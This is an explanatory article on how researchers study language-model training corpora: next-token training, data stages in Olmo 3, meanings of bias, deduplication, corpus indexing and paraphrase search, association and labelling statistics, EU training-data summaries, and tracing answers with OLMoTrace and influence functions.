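# What training text reveals about the patterns and biases of language models

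## How models learn from text, and what would show that a behaviour comes from it

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Most of a model's knowledge and much of its writing style come from its training corpus, the collection of text that its developers train it on. Corpora now run to trillions of tokens, far more than any person could read, so researchers search, count and label them by machine and compare the results with what the models write. They want to know why a model gets one date right and another wrong, why it writes "he" for an engineer and "she" for a nurse, or where it picked up a stock phrase.

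A match between corpus and model is easy to find and hard to interpret. The reason lies in how training works.

### Predicting the next token

Suppose the phrase "The engineer said that" occurs 100 times in a corpus, and that the next word is "he" in 80 cases and "she" in the other 20. At each of these passages the model gives a probability to the word that actually follows, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that probability higher. The penalty that training tries to reduce is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the model gives "he" a probability of p and "she" the rest, the average penalty over the hundred passages is

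−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest where 0.8/p equals 0.2/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50. At p = 0.99 it rises to 0.93, because each of the 20 passages with "she" then gets a large penalty. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the text rather than towards the majority answer.

A table of counts is not enough to predict a model's behaviour, because the model's output depends on all the text before the blank, not only the last four words. If the paragraph has already introduced an engineer called Maria, "she" is close to certain, whatever the overall count. Many of the hundred passages will contain a clue like this, so the figure of 0.8 applies to the phrase on its own, and the corpus may hardly contain it in that form.

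The model also generalises. It uses the same parameters for every phrase, so passages about mechanics, architects and people called Maria all shift the probability of "he" after "engineer". This is why a model can continue a sentence that nobody has ever written, and why the number of times any one phrase appears in the training text doesn't determine the model's output.

A model's output also depends on sampling, the separate step that picks one token using the probabilities the model produces. If "he" has a probability of 80%, a program that draws in proportion to the probabilities will write it about 80 times in 100. One that always takes the most likely token will write it 100 times. A common intermediate setting, a "temperature" of 0.5, squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives about 94. The same model can therefore look faithful to its corpus or badly skewed, depending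 on a setting unrelated to the corpus. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, add that the wording of a prompt and the order of the examples in it change the output. Because a single chatbot answer is weak evidence, careful studies read the probabilities directly or draw many samples.

### The stages of training and their data

Developers train a model in stages, on very different kinds of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of this process, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The post-training total below comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

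| Stage | Size in Olmo 3 | Main contents | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 5.9 trillion tokens | web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics, encyclopedias | next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | text written by models, selected web pages, code | next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens | long documents, many of them academic PDFs | next token |
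| Post-training | about 45 billion tokens | example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, tasks with rewards | imitation, preference, reward |

Pretraining supplies some 97% of the tokens, and most of them come from the web. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier corpus from the same institute, with about three trillion tokens. Of these, 81% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. Code made up 13%, Reddit 3%, scientific papers 2%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together about 0.1%.

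Developers filter and reweight web text before training on it. Soldaini and colleagues cut roughly 200 terabytes of raw text down to 11. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and used the results to raise the share of science and software. Their method also repeats the text that a classifier scores highest. In one illustration, it removes the bottom 40% and includes the top 5% seven times. A count on the open web can therefore be a poor guide to what a model was trained on, and even a count in the source collection will be misleading if it ignores the repeats.

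Midtraining is a shorter stage that continues next-token prediction on selected text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes its data as a smaller, higher-quality mixture, which developers use to improve skills such as mathematics and reasoning while making gradually smaller adjustments to the parameters. In Olmo 3, about 57% of the midtraining mixture comes from sources labelled synthetic, meaning that models wrote or rewrote the text. These sources include invented mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs made from Reddit threads, and step-by-step reasoning from other developers' models. Ordinary web pages make up about 27%. A model therefore picks up some of its manner from older models at this stage, and a search of human writing will not find the source.

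These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the recipe for the Olmo 3 chat model, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, the model first learns to imitate 2.1 million example conversations. The largest group in the published breakdown, about 302,000, comes from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The model then trains on about 150,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Finally, the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones, for example when a program confirms that a solution is correct.

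Training on preferences and rewards does not aim to match the proportions in a text, and it can move an answer's probability from 0.8 to nearly 1 or nearly 0. Post-training accounts for less than 1% of Olmo 3's tokens, but it comes last and directly shapes the behaviour that users see. An explanation of a chatbot's habits therefore needs to consider post-training as well as the pretraining corpus.

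### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word "bias" for three different things, and quite a few disputes about language models are really about which one people mean.

In the engineer example, if 70% of engineers are men and the corpus refers to them as "he" 80% of the time, the text is skewed relative to the world. If the model then gives "he" a probability of 0.9, the model is skewed relative to its text. Whether the output is unfair is a separate question. One reader could reasonably object even to a model that gave exactly 0.7, because they think an assistant should not guess a stranger's sex at all, while another could accept 0.7 because it is accurate.

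Measurement can show how far a text departs from the world, or a model from its text, but it cannot settle what is fair. Studies also do not always specify which world or which text they are using. The world could mean engineers today or engineers over the decades in which people wrote the text, and the text could mean the raw web or the corpus after filtering and repetition. Skews can also cancel out. A model that gave "he" a probability of 0.7 would match the workforce while departing from its own corpus. Calling that model "unbiased" without saying relative to what would hide the fact that something in training pulled it away from the text.

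### Correlation, tracing and data interventions

Say that the corpus favours "he" for engineers and so does the model. Does the model do it because of those sentences?

Correlation is the easiest evidence to gather. A researcher takes a few hundred occupations, counts the pronouns near each one in the corpus, measures the model's pronoun probabilities, and checks whether the two rise and fall together. This shows whether a property of the text predicts the behaviour across many cases. The typical error is to overlook a common cause. Occupations with many male pronouns also have many male first names, male biographies and male characters in fiction, and the example conversations used in post-training may have the same skew. Any of these could cause the model's behaviour, while the pronoun count merely correlates with it.

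*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) shows that inferring a model's behaviour from measurements of its training text can be badly wrong. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues first measured two corpora, then trained models on altered versions of them. Text that a classifier rated high in quality differed little from low-quality text in profanity or toxicity. Models trained after the low-quality text was removed produced substantially more toxic passages than models trained on the unfiltered text, although the measurements suggested little change. Longpre and colleagues concluded that the characteristics of a text do not predict what filtering it will do.

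Tracing works backwards from one output to the training documents it came from. A researcher can search the corpus for passages that share a run of words with the output, or use influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if one document had more or less weight in training. Tracing is most convincing when the output contains something rare, such as a factual error that only two web pages share. However, a document can resemble the output without having caused it. For example, thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France. A search will find many of them, but deleting any one would not change the model's answer, which may come just as much from hotel listings and train timetables that never state the fact.

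Only a data intervention, which trains models on corpora that differ in one respect and compares their behaviour, tests cause directly. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the age of the text, the filters or the mix of sources. They kept everything else the same, so they could attribute systematic differences between the models to the change in the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a version that needs less compute because it starts from a trained model. They continued training on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

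Interventions are hard to run at full scale. Training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors and cost about $2.75 million, which is too expensive to repeat for every question about the data. Experimenters therefore use small models and often stop training early. Soldaini and colleagues, for example, tested their choices for *Dolma* on models of 1.2 billion parameters and ended each run at 150 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues warn that models this small may do no better than chance on some tasks, and that differences between models can be too small to distinguish from noise in the test. A null result from a small model is therefore weak evidence that the data has no effect. Effects can also change in size as models grow. Longpre and colleagues found that models do worse on test material much older or newer than their corpus, and that this loss was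 greater in the larger of the two sizes they tried.

Another problem is that experimenters studying a narrow theme often add synthetic documents, which are texts that a model has written for use in training. These tend to repeat one point in uniform prose, so even a large effect may not reflect what real web text does, where the relevant passages are scattered and contradictory. More generally, an intervention on the training text shows that a kind of text can produce a behaviour. Showing that a particular finished model got the behaviour this way requires evidence about that model's own corpus.

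### Open and closed training data

Counting requires the training corpus, tracing requires the corpus and the model, and a good intervention also requires the training recipe. Many companies let anyone download their models but do not release the training text. Soldaini and colleagues list Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen among these models. Researchers therefore often use the same few models, such as Pythia and OLMo. Pythia is a suite of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The OLMo models come with their data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

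The leading companies do not publish their corpora, but the EU's AI Act now requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give the amount of data within broad ranges, name the large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, with a lower requirement for small firms. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

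Compliance started slowly. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five summaries, none from a major provider, for their *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. That work grew into a tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, run by the AI Accountability Lab. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and counted 46 more models that, in the lab's view, should have one. It grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+.

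The summaries received low marks because they give little detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest range on the form, so the actual figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. It names one dataset, Common Crawl, and lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources", instead of the domain names the form calls for. It does confirm that OpenAI trained on synthetic data from its own earlier models and may have used ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is similar. It gives the same size range, names Common Crawl, lists types of site instead of domain names, and reports using synthetic data and a portion of text from "acquired physical texts".

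In August 2026 the lab complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawls and that most did not state which version of Common Crawl they used. The version matters because Common Crawl had published 97 snapshots by February 2024, and *Dolma* drew on 25 of them. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

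Even if companies complied fully with the rule, outsiders could not count how often any word appears in the training text. Lawmakers wrote the rule mainly for copyright holders and others with rights to enforce, who need only a list of domains for many purposes. Explanations of what GPT-6 Astra or Claude writes therefore rest on an analogy with open models. The analogy has some basis, since both companies name Common Crawl, the largest source of *Dolma*. It is weakest for the licensed archives, user conversations and synthetic documents, which no one outside the companies can inspect.

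## How very large text collections are searched, counted and labelled

Researchers who want to study an open model's training corpus usually start by downloading several terabytes of text. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) analyses ten such corpora, totalling more than 35 terabytes. They include C4 (a cleaned set of web pages from Common Crawl), the Pile, and RedPajama (an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model). The computing costs little compared with training. The paper's analyses of C4's 365 million documents took about 47 hours on one large rented machine and cost roughly $440, not counting the search engine.

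Researchers usually remove duplicates from the text, build an index, and count words and phrases. To measure properties that word lists can't capture, they label a random sample and check the labels by hand.

### Removing duplicates

Web text is very repetitive because news stories appear on many sites and shops generate pages from templates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that one 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's makers had already removed duplicate paragraphs.

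The simplest way to find identical documents is to compute a hash of each one, a short number that is the same whenever the text is the same. Hashing is fast, but a single extra space changes the number. For example, peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, yet Elazar and colleagues found no document with identical text in both.

To find near-duplicates, a program breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and compares the sets from two documents. The Jaccard index is the number of n-grams the documents share divided by the number that occur in either. "The bridge opened in May" and "The bridge opened in June" each contain four word pairs. They share three, and five different pairs occur in total, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6.

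Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents. A method called MinHash gets around this by hashing every n-gram and keeping only the smallest resulting numbers as a signature for the document, because similar documents tend to have the same smallest numbers. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, two documents with a Jaccard index of s become a candidate pair with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

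The chance that the method flags a pair is about 2% at a similarity of s = 0.6, 30% at 0.7 and over 99% at 0.8, so it skips most loosely similar pairs and catches nearly all close ones. A slower comparison then checks the flagged pairs.

Neither method catches a passage that recurs inside otherwise different documents. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues searched for any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. In C4 they found that 3% of documents were near-duplicates and 7% of tokens belonged to repeated passages. Elazar and colleagues, who compared hashes of whole documents, found no duplicates in C4. A statement that a corpus has been deduplicated therefore means little unless the method is also given.

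For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used all three methods in turn. Removing identical copies eliminated 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. The other two methods reduced that to 9.7 billion.

Whether to count before or after removing duplicates depends on the purpose of the count. A study of what people write should count the wedding passage once, because it is one piece of writing. But C4 contains the passage 61,036 times, and this repetition affects models trained on it. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. Some corpora remove duplicates but keep information about repetition. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and gives it a weight that rises with the size of the group, up to a cap meant to limit the influence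 of spam.

### Two kinds of index

Reading terabytes of text for every query would take too long, so researchers build an index once and search that. For example, the words in the sentence "the nurse said the doctor said no" can be numbered from 1 to 7.

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. For each word it lists the places where the word occurs:

- doctor: 5
- no: 7
- nurse: 2
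- said: 3, 6
- the: 1, 4

To find the phrase "the doctor", a program looks for a position in the list for "the" that comes directly before one in the list for "doctor", such as positions 4 and 5. To find documents that contain both "nurse" and "doctor" anywhere, it keeps the documents that appear on both words' lists.

Elazar and colleagues used an inverted index called Elasticsearch. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (*The ROOTS Search Tool*, 2023) built another for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte training corpus of the multilingual model BLOOM. They cut the documents into snippets of at most 128 words and ranked them with BM25, a standard score that favours snippets containing many of the query's words, especially the rarer ones. BM25 ignores word order, so a highly ranked snippet may contain the query's words but mean something else.

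A suffix array is less familiar. A suffix is the text from a given word to the end, so the example sentence has seven of them. Sorting them alphabetically gives this:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | doctor said no |
| 2 | 7 | no |
| 3 | 2 | nurse said the doctor said no |
| 4 | 6 | said no |
| 5 | 3 | said the doctor said no |
| 6 | 4 | the doctor said no |
| 7 | 1 | the nurse said the doctor said no |

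The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 7, 2, 6, 3, 4, 1. The program stores only these numbers and the original text. Because the rows are sorted, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. "Said" begins rows 4 and 5, so it occurs twice, while "said the" begins only row 5, so it occurs once. To find the first and last matching rows, the program repeatedly halves the list, as a person does when looking up a word in a dictionary. A list of a trillion entries needs about 40 halvings.

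*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used this method to make 5 trillion tokens searchable. Counting a phrase in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase had two tokens or a thousand. OLMoTrace, a tool for matching a model's answer to its training text, uses the same index.

The main difficulty is storage. According to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, a suffix array takes about six times as much space as the text, and an Elasticsearch index takes about twice as much space as the text. Their compressed index takes only 44% as much space as the text, which let them index 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. However, searches are slower, and a query of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

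A suffix array is better than an inverted index for finding an exact string, such as a suspicious sentence from a chatbot's answer. It handles gaps between words poorly, because "The nurse said she" and "the nurse, who was tired, said she" are far apart in the sorted list. Infini-gram can still return documents that contain two given phrases. An inverted index handles gaps easily, but it must compare enormous lists to find long phrases made of common words. With either index, a search for an exact phrase misses every paraphrase, and in ROOTS Search it also misses the same words with different capitals or punctuation.

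### Searching for paraphrases

Soft matching extends a search to words with similar meanings. It uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

*SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) combines word vectors with an inverted index. For the query "homemade bombs", the program compares "homemade" with every word in the vocabulary and keeps the words whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, then does the same for "bombs". It merges the position lists of the matching words into one list for each query word, then looks for neighbouring positions in the two lists, as in an exact search. The slow vector arithmetic involves only the vocabulary, which is tiny compared with the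 corpus.

An exact search for "homemade bombs" in 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia gave 107 hits. The soft search gave 1,473, including "home-made grenades" and "homemade missiles". Deguchi and colleagues also tried dense vector search, which represents a whole passage by one vector. It returned broadly related articles, such as one about surviving an atomic attack. It also has no natural way to produce a count, because the user decides how many results to take.

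Researchers should read soft matches before counting them as paraphrases, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and often have similar vectors. For example, Deguchi and colleagues list "Edward had died in" as a match for "John was born in". A count of soft matches for a claim could easily include sentences that deny it.

The original SoftMatcha could not handle corpora of a trillion tokens. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) can, because it uses a suffix array, extends the query one word at a time and drops every variant that never occurs in the corpus. Most searches of 1.4 trillion tokens take under 0.3 seconds, and matches can now be a word longer or shorter than the query. It still compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

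Yoneda and colleagues searched the corpus for 2,564 test questions. Exact matching flagged 338 of them. Soft matching added 36, and a reading confirmed 29 of these as real matches, some differing only by a comma or a number. For text that people copy, exact search therefore catches most of what soft search catches. Opinions and stereotypes are worded much more freely, and this test is a poor guide to how many of those a soft search would find.

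### What the counts show

Some of Elazar and colleagues' results for six of their ten corpora show how much these collections differ. The classifier in the table is a small program trained to recognise toxic sentences, while the word list flags any document that contains a listed term.

| Corpus | Documents with an exact duplicate | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by word list | Phone numbers, estimated |
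|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0% | 5.8% | 0.01% | 20 million |
| OpenWebText | 0% | 16.5% | 13.8% | 0.5 million |
| OSCAR | 38% | 9.6% | 9.0% | 107 million |
| The Pile | 66% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 38 million |
| RedPajama | 49% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 70 million |
| peS2o | under 1% | 9.6% | 17.0% | 0.2 million |

Most duplicates in the Pile are deliberate, because its makers repeated sources they considered good. The duplicates in OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, include 1.8 million copies of a notice that visitors must register before logging in.

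The toxicity columns differ most for C4, whose makers had deleted pages containing words on a blocklist. A second word list finds almost nothing there, but the classifier still flags one document in 17. The word list also flags a larger share of peS2o's academic papers than of the documents in any web corpus. Length may explain part of this, because Elazar and colleagues count a document as toxic if it contains a single hit, and a typical peS2o paper has about 4,600 tokens, or some 200 sentences. A method that wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 1,000 would flag 18% of harmless papers that long. Toxicity rates for long and short documents are therefore not comparable.

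Elazar and colleagues also searched for benchmarks, the sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. A model that has trained on the questions may score well from memory. For 15 of 82 benchmarks, at least 5% of the test items appeared in one or more of four corpora. RedPajama contained every item of COPA, a test of cause and effect, while C4 contained 0.6% of them. Xu and colleagues report finding up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading test, in the web text they indexed. But for reading tests they searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match doesn't show that the web text included the question.

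### Measuring association

Raw counts can't show whether two words belong together. "She" appears near almost every noun, simply because it is common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

P(x) is the share of text windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. Suppose a researcher divides a corpus into 1,000,000 windows, and "nurse" occurs in 2,000 of them, "she" in 100,000, and both in 500. If the words were unrelated, "she" would appear in a tenth of the "nurse" windows, or 200. The actual count of 500 is 2.5 times that, so the PMI is log₂(2.5), or about 1.3. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

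PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a misspelt surname occurs in only one window and that window also contains "nurse", the two words appear together once, compared with the 0.002 times expected by chance. This gives a PMI of about 9, far above the score for "she". Researchers therefore usually set a minimum count.

The result also depends on the size of the window. In a ten-word window, "she" often refers to the nurse, but in a whole document it may refer to anybody. Elazar and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they measured the sentiment of text around words for genders, religions and races. They averaged over whole sentences and got neutral or slightly positive scores for most words. The Pile's creators had earlier used only the words that most often appear nearby, and found slightly negative scores for most words in their corpus. Elazar and colleagues attributed the difference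 to the method.

### Sampling and labelling

To estimate how many documents argue for a tax cut or give medical advice, researchers have to read a random sample of them, because counting words isn't enough. If a share p of the sample has the property, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the sample size. The size of the corpus hardly affects this error. If 2% of a sample of 10,000 documents has the property, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so the true share very probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%.

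The choice between sampling documents and sampling tokens matters because documents vary widely in length and models train on tokens. The longest document in the Pile, an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, is only one of 211 million documents but contains as many tokens as about 78,000 documents of median length.

Even a sample of ten thousand documents takes a long time to read, so researchers increasingly have a language model label it, using a written definition of the category. To check how reliable the model's labels are, people label part of the sample themselves without seeing its answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the model's precision, the share of the documents it flags that belong to the category, and its recall, the share of the documents in the category that it flags.

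The human labels need checking too. At least two people should label the same documents, but their raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose each puts 3% of documents in the category, and they agree on 95% of all documents. Two people who each picked 3% at random would agree on about 94.2%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.95 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942), or about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two people mostly flag different documents, so their labels don't provide a consistent standard for measuring a model's accuracy.

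Labelling errors distort an estimated share in a predictable way. If the true share is p, the recall is r, and the labeller wrongly flags a fraction f of the other documents, then it flags a share of

q = p·r + (1 − p)·f

A labeller that has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of other documents can estimate the share of a common category fairly well but greatly overestimate that of a rare one. In a million documents, if the category makes up 30%, the labeller flags 270,000 correctly and 7,000 wrongly. The resulting estimate of 27.7% is a little low but usable. If the category makes up only 0.1%, there are 1,000 true cases. The labeller finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 9,990 other documents. The estimated share is then 1.09%, about eleven times the true share, and only about one flagged document in twelve is a real case.

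In principle, a researcher can solve the equation for the true share: p = (q − f)/(r − f). For rare categories, however, a small error in f can greatly change the result. If a researcher uses the check set to estimate f at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected share comes out at 0.21%, about twice the true value. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points would take some 10,000 hand-labelled documents.

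Reading a random sample of the flagged cases is easier. Elazar and colleagues did this with phone numbers, searching for digit patterns and checking up to 100 matches per corpus by hand. They found 505 million matches in The Stack, a collection of computer code, but only 9% of those checked were real phone numbers. Most were other long numbers. This suggests that The Stack contains about 45 million phone numbers, though with only 100 matches checked, anything from about 20 to 80 million is plausible. In RedPajama, 94% of the checked matches were real. The Stack therefore probably contains fewer phone numbers than RedPajama, even though it had nearly seven times as many matches.

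Reading the flagged documents doesn't show how many true cases the labeller missed, so Elazar and colleagues don't report recall. In the example with 1,000 true cases, the 100 that the labeller missed are among 989,000 unflagged documents, and a person would have to read nearly 10,000 of these, on average, to find one. Searching by keyword helps, but it tests recall only on cases that contain the keywords.

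A labeller may also make more mistakes on one group of texts than on another. This matters especially for political classifiers, because an error that affects one side more than the other looks just like a political skew in the corpus.

### Common ways to miscount

Many words and names have several meanings. Piktus and colleagues found that "LLM" in ROOTS means "large language model" in academic papers, but mostly a law degree or a type of company in the text from OSCAR. They also found 231 references to the "death of Queen Elizabeth". These concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, so BLOOM could not have learned from them about the death of Elizabeth II in 2022.

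Quoted text is difficult to count correctly. Earlier research had found that the model GPT-3 often continued the words "Two Muslims walked into" with violence. When Piktus and colleagues searched ROOTS for the phrase, they found papers studying that bias. A simple count would have treated this research on a stereotype as examples of it. The shorter query "Two Muslims" was more informative. Many passages from OSCAR mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. Irony causes the same problem, since "what a brilliant idea" often means the opposite. Instructions to a labeller should therefore explain how to handle quoted, ironic and rejected claims, and the check set should include some. Some counts should still include such passages, because a model also learns to predict quoted words.

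Duplicates can make a weak association look strong. Suppose that 300 of the 500 windows containing both "nurse" and "she" are copies of one recruitment advert. If all but one of the copies are removed, 201 such windows remain where chance predicts about 170, and the PMI falls from 1.3 to 0.2. The higher score may still be the better guide to a model trained on all 300 copies, but it is poor evidence of how people in general write about nurses.

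Finally, the indexed text may not be what the model trained on. Elazar and colleagues note that for six of the ten corpora, the model usually associated with the corpus used a different version or a private original. OpenWebText, for instance, is an outside reconstruction of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2. Even an official corpus can differ from the training text. BLOOM's developers removed personal data from the OSCAR part of ROOTS before training, but the stored dataset still contains it, so a search can turn up an email address that BLOOM never trained on. Text can also be lost when a corpus is compiled. Piktus and colleagues found a news article in OSCAR whose opening paragraphs are absent from ROOTS, and anyone who searched only OSCAR would wrongly assume that BLOOM had trained on them.

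## Tracing one answer back to training documents

Counts describe a whole corpus, but people often want to know where one answer came from. Searching the training data for the answer's words takes seconds and can cover trillions of tokens. Influence functions require far more computation, but they estimate how training documents affected the answer, which a word search can't do.

### Matching an answer word for word

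OLMoTrace is a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches the training data of its OLMo models for the words of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The program finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur in the training data. Starting from each word, it looks up the rest of the answer in a suffix array and checks how far the nearest entries match. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one, and a run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
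2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. Four words that each make up 1% of the corpus score 10⁻⁸, while two words that each occur once per million tokens score 10⁻¹². A short run of rare words can therefore beat a longer run of common ones.
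3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and also merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by their BM25 score against the user's question and the model's answer combined.

For the OLMo 2 32B chat model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the midtraining and post-training data. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps averaged 4.46 seconds per answer.

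In one published example, the model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool listed training documents that contain these words. Most documents from pretraining have a link to the original web page, so a user can check the claim against its source. In another example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

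The matches are often only loosely related to the conversation. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document listed averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 37% of the first-listed documents scored 0 or 1, meaning they were off topic, too broad or not informative enough. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave broadly similar scores.

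Even a relevant match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. For example, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the line of its solution calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears word for word in its post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, but many correct solutions would contain it, so a model that had never seen it could easily write it too. OLMoTrace can't distinguish these cases, because it compares texts and does not use the model's parameters.

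A missing match is weak evidence too, because small changes in wording break up the runs. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer code. They cut fragments from 100,000 code snippets, replaced some of the names in them with random strings, and checked how highly each search method ranked the original. A method scored 100% if it always ranked the original first and 50% if it always ranked it second. On fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3%, 45.3 points below their own method. That method first compares vectors representing whole snippets, then small pieces of the code.

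The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the other method was scored on a test where only half the fragments went through the renaming procedure. OLMoTrace fails on renamed code because each new name interrupts a run, and the short pieces that remain occur in many files. On fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name, it did better than the other method. An answer that paraphrases its source would cause the same problem as renamed code.

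### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it and retrain the model, but doing this for millions of documents is impractical. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, and suppose that training has minimised J(θ), the average penalty over N documents. Now give one document, m, a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimise

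J(θ) + ε·L(m, θ)

where L(m, θ) is the penalty on document m. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of these slopes, one for each parameter, so the new parameters satisfy

∇J(θ) + ε·∇L(m, θ) = 0

As ε rises from zero, the parameters must shift to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(m, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

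H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope of J changes as each parameter changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push on the parameters into a shift in their values. The same push moves the parameters further in directions where the average penalty is nearly flat.

The remaining step is to find how this shift changes the answer. Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Multiplying each slope of f by the shift in that parameter, and adding up the results, gives the influence of document m:

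influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

The ᵀ means this multiplying and adding. If the influence is positive, giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. Multiplying the influence by −1/N estimates the effect of deleting the document.

We can check the formula on the earlier example of the engineer, where "he" follows the phrase in 80 passages and "she" in 20. The only parameter is p, the probability of "he", and training sets it to 0.8. At that value, the Hessian is 0.8/p² + 0.2/(1 − p)², or 6.25. One more passage with "he" has the penalty −ln p, whose slope is −1/p, or −1.25. The shift per unit of weight is 1.25/6.25, or 0.2. One passage added to the hundred has a weight of 0.01, so the formula gives a rise in p of 0.002, to 0.802. The exact answer is 81/101, or 0.80198.

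An extra passage with "she" has a slope of 5 and lowers p by 0.008, four times as much. The model gave "she" a low probability, so that passage produces a larger correction. Influence therefore differs from a count, which weights every passage equally.

### Approximations for large models

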